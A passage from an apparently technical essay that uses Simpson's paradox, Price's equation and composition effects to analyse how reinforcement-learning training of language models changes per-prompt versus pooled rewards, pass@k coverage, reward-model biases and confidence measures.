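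According to *Generalizing Contextual Analysis* (Bourrat, 2016), Okasha later changed his position on soft selection. His 2006 book still generally preferred contextual analysis to Price's equation, but held that Price's equation gives the right answer in this case.

Bourrat accepts neither method here. He describes two groups with the same average trait but different mixtures of members. The same type of organism has four offspring on average in one group and five in the other. Contextual analysis can't explain this difference, because it uses only the organism's own trait and the group average, and both are the same in the two groups. He prefers a regression that lets each group have its own constant, to allow for a further cause.

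For the idealised policy update, which multiplies each response's probability by $e^{\eta A}$ and then rescales, we know what that constant is:

$$\log\omega=\eta A-\log N_x$$

where $N_x$ is the factor that makes the new probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to 1. It depends on the advantages of all responses to the prompt, so two prompts with the same trait rate can have different constants.

Group selection still has no agreed definition. Gardner's (2017) glossary defines between-group selection in two ways, one for Price's method and one for contextual analysis. Field biologists often use contextual analysis. *The Group-Level Consequences of Sexual Conflict in Multigroup Populations*, a study of aggressive mating, uses it because Price's method can count a by-product of individual selection as group selection. For training, the choice of method changes how we describe an update but not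 the predicted trait rate, since both methods divide the same total.

### Where the comparison with training fails

In the altruism example, organisms change one another's fitness. A checker or reward model normally scores each response separately, so one response can't raise another's reward. The responses affect one another only through the group mean. If one response's reward in a group of eight rises by 1, the mean rises by 1/8 and every other response's advantage falls by 1/8, before any division by the standard deviation.

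Even if responses could help one another, GRPO would discourage it. Suppose a response could give up $c$ of its own reward to raise the reward of every other response in its group by $d$. Its advantage would change by

$$-c-\frac{(G-1)d-c}{G}=-\frac{G-1}{G}\,(c+d).$$

The first term on the left is the loss of reward, and the second is the change in the group mean. A larger benefit to the others lowers the helper's advantage. Sober and Wilson's altruists could make up for a similar disadvantage because their group grew, but the total probability of the responses to a prompt is fixed.

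The two cases also differ in why some groups do better than others. Altruists make their own group grow, while the trait in the easy/hard example doesn't affect how easy the prompt is. Contextual analysis doesn't reveal this difference. It assigns +0.210 to group selection in the filtering example, as though a high trait rate on a prompt improved the responses to it. The regression doesn't include difficulty, so it attributes the effect of difficulty to the trait rate.

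The altruism model also repeatedly mixes the groups and forms new ones, as Chuang and colleagues did when they pooled and diluted their bacteria. Mixing allows altruists from a fast-growing group to enter other groups in the next generation. A policy update has no mixing step, so making a response to the easy prompt more likely doesn't turn it into a response to the hard prompt.

The model's weights connect the prompts, and the two-level equation has no separate term for spillover between them. In the earlier case, a compliment raises reward by 0.3 on a request for feedback on a poem and lowers it by 0.1 on an arithmetic question, and half the responses to each contain one. If a single parameter controls compliments on both prompts, training raises it because the gain on the poem request is larger than the loss on the arithmetic question. An increase of 0.2 in the log-odds takes the rate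 of compliments from 50% to 55% on both.

Price's equation attributes all of this increase to selection within prompts, since neither prompt grew. On the arithmetic question, though, responses with compliments earned less reward than those without, and they became more common because of rewards on the other prompt. The within-prompt term therefore includes changes in one prompt's response probabilities that were caused by rewards on another. *Beyond formal equivalence*, a paper on group and multilevel selection theory, makes the same general point about biology, that the within-group and between-group terms don't by themselves determine the level at which selection acts.

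Despite these differences, it remains true, as in soft selection, that a trait that becomes less common on every prompt must also become less common overall if the prompt weights stay fixed. Spillover can change the trait's rate on any prompt, but the average can't rise if the rate falls on all of them. Altruism could increase overall while declining within every group only because the groups' shares of the population changed.

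### When prompts grow or shrink

A prompt counts as growing when its share of the data increases. Price intended his theory to cover selection of any kind, and *The Price Equation Since Price* (Mann, 2025) repeats his example of a chemist mixing solutions from a row of flasks. If the chemist takes more from the flasks with higher concentrations, the mixture is more concentrated than the average flask, although the solution in each flask is unchanged. Similarly, the overall trait rate can rise without any change in the policy if prompts on which the trait is common become a larger share of the data.

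Chuang and colleagues use a form of Price's equation that covers this case. Let $T(x)$ be the trait rate on prompt $x$ before the change and $\Delta T(x)$ the amount by which it changes. Let $W(x)$ be the prompt's new weight divided by its old one. The overall trait rate then changes by

$$\Delta T=\mathrm{Cov}_x\big(W(x),T(x)\big)+\mathbb{E}_x\big[W(x)\,\Delta T(x)\big],$$

where the covariance and the average use the old weights. If the weights stay fixed, $W(x)$ is 1 for every prompt. The first term then disappears, leaving the average change in behaviour.

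Filtering by reward changes the prompt weights, multiplying the easy prompt's share of the data by 1.64 and the hard prompt's by 0.36, so the first term is 0.3 × 0.64 = +0.192. Developers can also change the weights by choosing different training prompts, and users can change them by asking the finished model different questions.

Two prompts can have equal numbers of examples in the final data even if their weights changed, because $W(x)$ compares each prompt's final share with its initial share. Gildenhuys uses an invented version of the Berkeley case to argue that a Simpson's reversal doesn't require the departments to contribute unequally to the total number of acceptances. Two departments each admit 50 people, one from 83 applicants and the other from 125. Neither discriminates against women, but most of the men apply to the first and most of the women to the second. With 104 applicants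 of each sex, the university admits 56 men and only 44 women. Each department contributes half of the admitted students, but their shares of the applicants were 40% and 60%. Two prompts with 50 kept responses each would have the same initial and final shares as the departments if one needed 83 attempts and the other 125.

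## When every prompt improves and the total gets worse

An average over prompts can fall even though the model has improved on every prompt, but only if the prompt weights change.

### The fixed-mix result

Let $w(x)$ be the weight of prompt $x$, with all the weights adding up to 1, and let $R_0(x)$ and $R_1(x)$ be the average reward on that prompt before and after training. The overall average changes by

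$$\bar R_1-\bar R_0=\sum_x w(x)\,\big[R_1(x)-R_0(x)\big].$$

The total is an average of per-prompt rewards with fixed, nonnegative weights, so it can't fall if reward rises on every prompt. The overall gain always lies between the smallest and largest gains on individual prompts. This holds for any training method and for any quantity averaged in the same way, including trait rates.

This is consistent with the Simpson's reversals in earlier sections, where the two pooled averages weighted the prompts differently. A before-and-after comparison on a fixed set of prompts gives each prompt the same weight both times.

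Leonard Savage gave a similar rule for decisions in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) and called it the *sure-thing principle*. In his example, a businessman is considering buying a property shortly before a presidential election. If he would buy it knowing the Republican will win, and would also buy it knowing the Democrat will win, he should buy it without knowing the result. Tables like Simpson's look like counterexamples, and Blyth's 1972 paper discussed them together with the principle.

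Judea Pearl supplied the missing condition in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (2014). An action that makes an outcome more likely in every subgroup also makes it more likely overall, as long as the action doesn't change the share of the population in each subgroup. Suppose the businessman would earn 100 under a Republican and nothing under a Democrat, and the property adds 10 in either case. If buying it cut the Republican's chances from 50% to 30%, his expected earnings would fall from 50 to 40, even though he would be better off with the property whoever won.

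In training, the action is updating the model or releasing a new one, and the subgroups are prompts. A fixed test set meets Pearl's condition because its mix of prompts stays the same, but live traffic and training logs may not meet it.

### The composition effect

When the weights change from $w_0$ to $w_1$, the change in the average has two parts:

$$\bar R_1-\bar R_0=\underbrace{\sum_x w_0(x)\big[R_1(x)-R_0(x)\big]}_{\text{within prompts}}+\underbrace{\sum_x \big[w_1(x)-w_0(x)\big]R_1(x)}_{\text{composition}}$$

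The sum of $w_0(x)R_1(x)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The second part is the *composition effect*, the change due to the new mix of prompts. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published this kind of split in *Components of a Difference Between Two Rates* (1955). Demographers need it because a country with good health care can have a higher death rate than a poorer country if its population is older.

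Here is an invented case in which a model gets better at both easy and hard prompts:

| | Share before | Share after | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompts | 80% | 50% | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Hard prompts | 20% | 50% | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| All prompts | | | 0.78 | 0.635 |

The within-prompt part is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.05 = +0.026. The composition effect is −0.3 × 0.92 + 0.3 × 0.35 = −0.171. Together they give the fall of 0.145.

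A much smaller shift in the mix can also lower the total. With the new success rates, the total is 0.92 minus 0.57 times the share of hard prompts, so it drops below the old 0.78 once that share passes 24.6%. If the share rises from 20% to 25%, the total falls even though the success rate improves on both kinds of prompt.

The sizes of the two parts depend on the choice of weights. The formula above weights the improvement by the old mix. Price's equation, in the form that allows prompts to grow, weights it by the new mix, which gives +0.035 for improvement and −0.18 for composition. Kitagawa averaged the old and new values, which here gives +0.0305 and −0.1755. The signs agree in this example because both success rates rose. If one had risen and the other fallen, the choice of mix could change the sign of the improvement part.

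A similar problem can remain within a category. "Easy" and "hard" are themselves groups of prompts, so the fixed-mix result applies to them only if the mix within each group is also fixed. Success on easy prompts could rise from 0.90 to 0.92 because the easiest of them became more common, with no change in the model.

The score on an unchanged mix of requests shows whether the model got better, and it rises from 0.78 to 0.806. The lower total still matters, because failures per 1,000 requests rise from 220 to 365 with the new mix. If a failure means a harmful answer, people receive more harmful answers than before, even though the new model is safer on every kind of request.

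### How a prompt mix changes

Users can change the mix of prompts by adjusting what they ask for. Someone who used a coding assistant for short scripts may hand it whole projects once the scripts work reliably. The better model then faces harder requests because it is better, which Pearl's condition excludes. To measure this, a developer would have to sort requests by difficulty in a way that doesn't depend on the current model's success rate.

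If problems are categorized by the model's current success rate, they can change categories as the model improves. Suppose "easy" means a success rate of at least 0.9. Two easy problems have rates of 0.95, and two hard ones have rates of 0.85 and 0.2. The model then improves from 0.85 to 0.9 on the first hard problem, which now counts as easy. The average for easy problems falls from 0.95 to 0.93 and the average for hard problems falls from 0.53 to 0.2, although the model did not get worse on any problem and its overall average rose. Statisticians call this effect the Will Rogers phenomenon.

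Training curricula often define difficulty this way. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, sort problems by how many attempts the current model needs to get its first correct answer. The five levels range from "easy", solved on the first attempt, to "beyond", not solved in 256. They re-sort the problems in each of three rounds and move training toward harder levels as the model masters the easier ones. Average training reward can then fall from one round to the next because the model has improved and is given harder problems.

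Ellison and colleagues' Aperture method changes the mix of training prompts before the main run starts. It trains briefly on 512 prompts, estimates how the success rate on every prompt moved, and favours prompts that are leaving the all-wrong range without reaching the all-right range. With groups of eight, a prompt that rises from 5% to 20% scores 0.412, while one that rises from 55% to 92% scores 0.001. Because the mix differs, average training reward isn't comparable between an Aperture run and an ordinary one. On a fixed set of mathematics tests, where the comparison is fair, the smaller model's accuracy was 39.5% with Aperture and 37.7% without it.

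Sampling rules that drop solved prompts cause the most abrupt change. Suppose training raises the success rates of three prompts from 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 to 0.2, 1 and 1. Their average rises from 0.63 to 0.73. If the trainer drops the two solved prompts and logs only the remaining one, the logged average falls from 0.63 to 0.20. This change of −0.43 is the sum of a within-prompt gain of 0.10 and a composition effect of −0.53.

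DAPO's dynamic sampling drops groups whose responses all get the same reward, rather than solved prompts, but the effect is almost as large. In this example, with groups of eight, the average over the retained groups would fall from about 0.61 to 0.24.

Real runs can produce shifts on this scale. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for 20 passes through the data. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a checker scores each answer as right or wrong. The share of problems with at least seven correct responses out of eight rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. A rule that dropped such problems would have removed about a sixth of all problems at the start and nearly two-thirds by the end.

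A changing mix may also affect what the model learns. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds*, a post about interleaving different training objectives, suggests that the outcome depends on how easily the model can distinguish the training environments and how strongly training pushes it to reuse the same circuitry. One possible result it describes is a policy that behaves differently in each environment.

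### When the model creates its own contexts

In long tasks, the model's earlier actions determine the contexts in which it acts later. For example, the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model that summarizes its own work to continue tasks that exceed its context window. Each summary becomes part of the text the model reads next, and training reinforces the summaries along with the other actions in successful attempts.

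An average over steps can therefore get worse while behaviour improves in every kind of context. For example, an agent might take ten routine steps and then, if it gets that far, ten more on a live server, where mistakes are easier to make. The table covers 100 attempts at the same task before and after training.

| | Steps before | Unsafe before | Steps after | Unsafe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
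| Routine | 1,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| Live server | 200 | 10% | 800 | 8% |
| All steps | 1,200 | 2.5% | 1,800 | 3.8% |

The trained agent is safer in both settings, but its unsafe actions rise from 30 to 69 because it reaches the server on 80 attempts instead of 20.

Whether every prompt improved in this example depends on what counts as a prompt. If each step's context is a prompt, the agent improved on both kinds of prompt, but the mix shifted. If only the original instruction is a prompt, the mix never changed and the agent got worse, taking 0.69 unsafe actions per attempt instead of 0.30. The second definition is the right one for judging the training run, because the policy itself caused the shift. The earlier argument that a policy can't influence which prompt arrives was about single responses. In a long task, it applies only to the opening instruction.

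### A rising total with losses on some prompts

Even with a fixed mix of prompts, training on one prompt can lower reward on another, and the average still rises if the gains are larger. Evidence of this comes from a dispute about whether reinforcement learning teaches models to solve new problems or only makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve.

The dispute turns on a measure called *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If the model solves the problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, then

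$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k.$$

The average of pass@1 over a set of problems is the ordinary success rate. The average of pass@256 is roughly the share of problems the model can solve within 256 attempts, which researchers call its *coverage*.

Average pass@1 and average pass@256 can move in opposite directions. If training raises the success rate on one problem from 30% to 60% and lowers it on another from 2% to 0.1%, average pass@1 rises from 0.16 to 0.30. Average pass@256 falls from 0.997 to 0.61, because 256 attempts at the second problem nearly always included a solution before training and usually don't afterward.

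For any single problem, pass@k goes up whenever $p$ goes up. The fixed-mix result then implies that if coverage (average pass@k) falls on a fixed set of problems by more than sampling error can explain, the model must have got worse on at least one of them.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found such falls across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models (the same models before that training) on one attempt, but the base models usually caught up and overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. In one experiment, they used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems and measured it along the way:

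| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The success rate on the training problems more than quadrupled, while coverage of those problems fell by 2.9 percentage points, a net loss of about 58 problems. Most of the decline in test coverage came late in training, when pass@1 on the test problems was barely improving.

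Scores didn't fall in every case. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms on MATH500, an easier benchmark, all six had slightly higher pass@256 (96.4% to 97.4%) than the base model (96.2%). REINFORCE++ also scored slightly higher than the base model on both sets of competition problems.

Yue and colleagues go further and argue that the base model sets an upper limit on what this kind of training can achieve. Their base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a sample of programming problems, the trained model failed four that the base model solved and solved one that the base model failed. Luck affects these counts, since a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 36% chance of failing all of 1,024 attempts.

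Two later results fit the view that training mostly makes existing solutions more frequent. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a model answered correctly only after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. This is weak evidence of a limit on what training can add, because the base model already succeeded on 23.5% of single attempts, so these problems were not especially hard for it. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and the trained model solved 19. The team cancelled a planned longer run because of this result, but acknowledges that 30 problems is a small sample and that it didn't test recipes designed for prolonged training.

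### Lucky answers

One reply is that pass@k overrates base models because they sometimes reach the right answer through bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate language model to check the reasoning and counts an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024 on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems.

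They explain this with a within-prompt covariance. If correct reasoning leads to a right answer with probability $\alpha$ and flawed reasoning with probability $\beta$, the covariance between correct reasoning and reward is $q(1-q)(\alpha-\beta)$, where $q$ is the share of responses with correct reasoning. The covariance is positive whenever $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$, so correct reasoning earns more reward on average on every such prompt, even though the reward depends only on the answer.

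Lucky answers can't explain the whole pattern. The advantage was less clear on two other benchmarks and absent on a third, Minerva, which includes many physics problems. Yue and colleagues manually checked the models' reasoning on school mathematics problems that the models rarely solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model had one for 23 of its 25. They also found narrower coverage in programming, where a response must pass every test and guessing rarely works.

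### Gains hidden in a net loss

Coverage is also a total, so it can fall even when some problems become solvable. Chen and colleagues found that some problems their base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems could no longer be solved. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

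They trace the losses to how quickly pass@k levels off as the success rate per attempt, $p$, rises. The slope of pass@k with respect to $p$ is $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. For a problem that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts, a small increase in $p$ raises pass@256 by about 198 times as much as it raises pass@1. For a problem that the model solves once in eight attempts, the same increase has practically no effect on pass@256. Almost any problem with a correct response in a group of eight therefore already has a pass@256 close to 1. Further training on it can add almost nothing to coverage, but it can still make the model's responses less varied and make it lose rare solutions to other problems.

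Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where every response in the group was wrong. GRPO gets no signal from such groups, so they gave each wrong response a reward of −1 without subtracting the group mean. This makes those responses less likely and leaves more probability for others, including correct ones. After this training, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks.

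Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, tested the same idea by choosing which problems to train on. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO for 512 steps on mathematics problems of different difficulty, leaving out those that remained unsolved after training. The table shows pass@128 on three benchmarks.

| Trained on | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
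|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| All problems | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy problems | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard problems | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

Training on hard problems preserved coverage much better than training on easy ones, although the gains over the base model were small, and there was no gain on Minerva. When Nguyen and colleagues extended training on the hard problems to 2,048 steps, overall coverage declined because the model could no longer solve some problems it had solved before, even though coverage kept rising on problems the base model had failed to solve.

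Selecting problems that the base model failed to solve exaggerates later gains, because scores on them can't fall and the unchanged base model would solve some of them if sampled again. But luck would help every trained model equally, and models trained on hard problems solved many more of the selected problems than models trained on the full set did. That comparison is better evidence of new capability than the gain alone.

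Nguyen and colleagues use these results to explain why earlier studies disagree. On a benchmark where the base model already does well, it has a lot to forget, and the losses outweigh the gains. On unfamiliar tasks, it has little to forget, so the gains show up in the total. In terms of the fixed-mix result, both kinds of study could be averaging the same per-problem changes over different sets of problems. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) similarly attributes the severity of the narrowing to the base model, the task and the length of training. It cites ProRL, a prolonged-training recipe that expanded coverage on some difficult tasks and levelled off on others.

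### Training that raises both measures

Some newer methods avoid the trade-off. Chen and colleagues developed one that mostly skips problems the model can already solve. It matched or exceeded the base model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks, though its pass@1 was somewhat lower than GRPO's (37.1% against 39.6% on OlympiadBench, for example). *Composition-RL* (2026), which trains on prompts composed from existing ones, also reports higher pass@k at every model size tested.

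Cai and colleagues report the largest gain. Averaged over five models, their curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5. But each round also includes a teacher model's worked solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of what the model being trained can solve. Yue and colleagues had already found that imitating a stronger model can expand coverage, so this result doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone would have expanded it.

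The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes a much larger run on programming tasks, in which average performance and the best result out of several attempts both improved on a held-out set throughout training. A base model's coverage therefore doesn't always limit what reinforcement learning can achieve, but we can't tell from the total whether Composer 2 lost the ability to solve some individual tasks.

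## Cases where the two correlations have been measured apart

The examples so far have compared average rewards across prompts, which assumes that all scores share one scale. This assumption holds for right-or-wrong rewards, where an average of 0.8 means that the model solves the prompt 80% of the time. Scores from a learned reward model may not be comparable across prompts, which affects how to read any correlation that pools them.

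### Reward models have no common zero

Developers usually fit a reward model to preferences with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring $y$ to $y'$, another response to the same prompt, depends only on the difference between their scores. If we add a constant $c(x)$ to every score for a prompt, the difference stays the same:

$$P(y\succ y'\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-[r(x,y)-r(x,y')]}}$$

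$$[r(x,y)+c(x)]-[r(x,y')+c(x)]=r(x,y)-r(x,y')$$

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that preference data can identify differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, but not the absolute values. The between-prompt covariance depends on the absolute values, so it may not reflect people's preferences at all.

Suppose one reward model gives the scores in the easy/hard example. A second gives the same scores but 0.64 lower on the easy prompt, and a third gives them 1.28 lower on that prompt. All three fit the preference data equally well and produce the same GRPO advantages, but their pooled covariances between trait and reward are +0.08, −0.016 and −0.112. If an auditor pooled the prompts, the sign they found would depend on which of the three models the developer had trained.

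One remedy is to fit a regression with a separate constant for each prompt, which absorbs the prompt's effect on the score. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti et al., 2024) did this for an open reward model and a dataset of 160,800 response pairs. A language model labelled each response for 19 features, and the regression estimated how much each feature added to the score. After the reward model was trained on the dataset, the estimate for harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, while the one for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. With two responses per prompt, a feature's estimate depends only on pairs in which one response has the feature and the other lacks it.

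Recent work doesn't always separate the two correlations. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) test for length bias by sorting solutions to many mathematics problems by length and averaging the predicted reward in each length range. Their own reward model gives nearly the same average in every range, while the others give lower averages to longer solutions. But longer solutions probably belong to harder problems, and the rewards for each problem include their own arbitrary constant, so the downward slope doesn't establish that a longer solution to the *same* problem gets a lower score.

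Another of their tests does compare responses to the same prompt, so the prompt's constant cancels in each comparison. They added a compliant opening phrase to 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data, then added it to both kinds equally often in the test data. The standard reward model's accuracy at picking the preferred response fell by 11.4 percentage points, and the new model's fell by 1.7.

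### Length and learned rewards

Length was one of the first traits for which researchers measured a within-prompt correlation with reward. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model against a reward model built from preferences. They used a 7-billion-parameter model and three datasets: WebGPT (general questions), Stack (technical questions) and RLCD (conversations). They calculated the correlation between length and reward across eight responses to each prompt, then averaged the correlations over prompts.

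They also trained reward models on data balanced so that the preferred response was no more likely to be the longer one. The table shows the correlations and the average response length before and after training with PPO.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-prompt correlation, standard reward model | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Within-prompt correlation, balanced data | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
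| Tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Tokens after training, standard reward model | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Tokens after training, balanced data | no result | 148 | 82 |

On Stack, balancing made the correlation slightly negative, and responses became shorter instead of longer. On RLCD, the correlation stayed high and responses still grew. With two other changes to reward-model training included, eleven combinations have both a correlation and a final length. Length rose in all ten with a positive correlation and fell in the one with a negative correlation.

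The correlation was a poor predictor of how much length changed. The largest increase on RLCD, from 59 to 112 tokens, came with the lowest of its four correlations, 0.43. The change in length also depends on how much responses vary, how long training runs and how updates on one prompt affect others.

These runs fit the argument that training follows the within-prompt correlation, but they don't rule out that it follows the pooled one, since on WebGPT the pooled correlation between length and reward was also strongly positive. A decisive experiment would need a trait whose two correlations with reward have opposite signs. No published study seems to have trained a language model on such a reward, or to have reported both correlations for flattery.

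Singhal and colleagues also estimated how much of the gain in reward came from longer responses. They grouped responses into length ranges of 20 tokens and compared rewards before and after training within each range. This left 2% of the gain unexplained by length on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. But each range mixes prompts. When responses to one prompt grow longer, they move into a range that previously contained responses to other prompts, whose rewards have different constants. The percentages could overstate or understate the role of length as a result. The within-prompt correlations don't have this problem.

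### Reasoning length and correct answers

With right-or-wrong rewards, the evidence instead links longer responses to lower reward. Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, sampled ten responses per question from two small reasoning models on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and the harder MATH. Wrong responses to MATH questions averaged more than 6,000 tokens, and correct ones fewer than 3,000. Across the four combinations of model and benchmark, the correlation between length and accuracy ranged from −0.16 to −0.72.

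Question difficulty could explain much of this. Questions that a model answered correctly all ten times had the shortest responses on average, and those it always got wrong had the longest. The contrast between these two sets strengthens the pooled correlation, but neither set would contribute any reward signal in GRPO.

Su and colleagues ranked the ten responses to each question by length. Accuracy peaked at the shortest or second-shortest response in three of the four combinations and at the fourth-shortest in the other, and the longest responses did poorly. Part of the decline may come from the limit of about 8,000 tokens per response, because a response cut off before it gives an answer gets no credit.

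Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, made the same kind of comparison with ten larger or more recent models. They sampled 16 responses to each of 300 competition mathematics problems and 198 graduate-level science questions. They dropped questions on which all 16 responses were right or all were wrong. For the rest, they subtracted the question's average length and average correctness from each response's values before calculating the correlation. In most models, responses with shorter reasoning were more often correct than longer ones to the same question.

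The relation was clearest on hard mathematics problems. On easier ones, some of the DeepSeek models did better with longer reasoning. The average within-question correlation therefore depends on the mix of problems, and the mix would also affect whether training at first made reasoning longer or shorter.

The share of reasoning steps in abandoned attempts gave more consistent results. Feng and colleagues used another model to map each response's steps and mark the abandoned ones. A higher share went with wrong answers in all ten models and on both sets of questions. They then sampled 64 responses per problem and picked the one with the smallest share, which raised accuracy on a mathematics competition by up to 10%. Removing failed attempts from wrong responses also helped models reach the right answer when they continued from the edited text. This is evidence that failed attempts cause some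 of the errors, which a correlation alone could not establish.

The correlation between response length and correctness usually has the same sign within questions as it does when questions are pooled, so this isn't a Simpson's reversal, but the pooled figure can still misstate the size of the within-question correlation. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) reports that wrong answers have longer reasoning on three datasets when all questions are pooled, and that harder questions get longer responses. These findings don't show how much an unusually long response to a *given* question should lower our confidence in it.

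### Confidence across questions and within them

A model's confidence in its answers can be accurate across questions and still fail to separate right from wrong answers to the same question. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, and always reports 95% confidence on the easy questions and 5% on the hard ones.

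This confidence score is perfectly calibrated, meaning that answers given with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time and answers given with 5% confidence are right 5% of the time. If the two confidence levels are equally common, the pooled correlation between confidence and correctness is 0.9. This correlation comes entirely from differences between questions, because all answers to the same question have the same confidence. A GRPO trainer that used this score as its reward would give every response an advantage of zero.

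Taubenfeld and colleagues measure *within-question discrimination*. They pair each right answer with each wrong answer to the same question and count how often the right one has the higher confidence. Guessing would give 50%. They tested four ways of getting a confidence score from a model, averaging the results over nine models and four benchmarks, with 30 responses per question.

The table compares this measure with calibration error, for which lower is better. For the last column, Taubenfeld and colleagues used each score to weight a majority vote among ten responses, then calculated how many fewer responses this took than an unweighted vote of the same accuracy.

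| Source of the confidence score | Calibration error | Within-question discrimination | Responses saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model states 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Model states a number from 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Probability of the whole response | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| Probability of answering "1" when asked to rate the response 0 or 1 | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The best-calibrated of the four scoring methods was the least useful for voting, while ranking the methods by within-question discrimination matched their order of usefulness. Four methods is a small sample, but the result makes sense because voting only compares answers to the same question.

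*The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), which examines whether a model relies more on its written reasoning when it is less confident, shows an even sharper difference between levels, with languages as the groups instead of prompts. In one comparison, the correlation between confidence and reliance was −0.97 across languages and −0.01 among questions in the same language. Over 216 combinations of models and measures, the average size of the correlation was 0.47 between languages and 0.06 within them. The paper calls this a structural Simpson's paradox but notes that the association mostly disappears within languages and doesn't reverse. The pattern is closer to Yule's illusory association, and it fits a cause that acts on a whole language, such as the model knowing less in it.

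### When the prompt reveals the user's aim

Subtracting each prompt's average reward removes differences in reward level between prompts, but it can't correct a reward model that has learned the wrong preference for a particular kind of prompt.

The two correlations can disagree when the people who write the prompts also judge the responses. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, medical experts ask specialised questions and like detailed, technical answers, while other users ask simpler questions and may want plainer ones. The data then contain few cases of a layperson judging an answer to a specialised question, so a reward model might learn that specialised questions call for jargon, when the preference depends on who is asking.

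Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested a similar problem on a public dataset in which annotators judged responses to requests for help on helpfulness, and responses to prompts meant to provoke harmful behaviour on harmlessness. Earlier researchers had added artificial labels for the missing combinations, such as which response to a provocative prompt was more helpful. This let Kobalczyk and van der Schaar vary how often the kind of prompt matched the criterion used to judge the responses, from 50% of the training examples (no link) to 100%.

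Each reward model received the judge's aim but not the kind of prompt. The base model took the aim as an additional input. An "adversarial" version had a separate output for each aim and a training penalty for encoding the kind of prompt in its internal summary of the text. The table gives each model's accuracy at predicting the preferred response on new examples.

| Training examples where prompt and aim match | Base, matched test | Base, mismatched test | Adversarial, matched test | Adversarial, mismatched test |
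|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.9% | 60.0% | 66.3% | 63.7% |
| 70% | 62.5% | 58.4% | 67.6% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 55.9% | 68.4% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 64.1% | 54.9% | 68.4% | 53.5% |

As the link strengthened, both models got better on matched examples and worse on mismatched ones. The adversarial version did better as long as the training data included some mismatches. Without any, it did slightly worse than the base model on mismatched examples, because the data provided no way to separate the effect of the prompt from that of the aim.

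A developer would probably test on examples collected in the same way as the training data, and this test would give a higher score to the reward model that generalises worse. For the adversarial model, accuracy on this test would rise from 65.0% with no link to 68.4% with a complete link. On an equal mix of matched and mismatched examples, accuracy would fall from 65.0% to about 61%.

The problem in this experiment comes from a preference that changes with the judge's aim, together with data in which the aim rarely varies independently of the prompt. Pooling prompts doesn't cause it, because every preference label compares two responses to the same prompt. If a developer used such a reward model in GRPO, its mistakes would carry over into the advantages. The experiment also gave the models a correct label for each judge's aim, which developers rarely have for real users.

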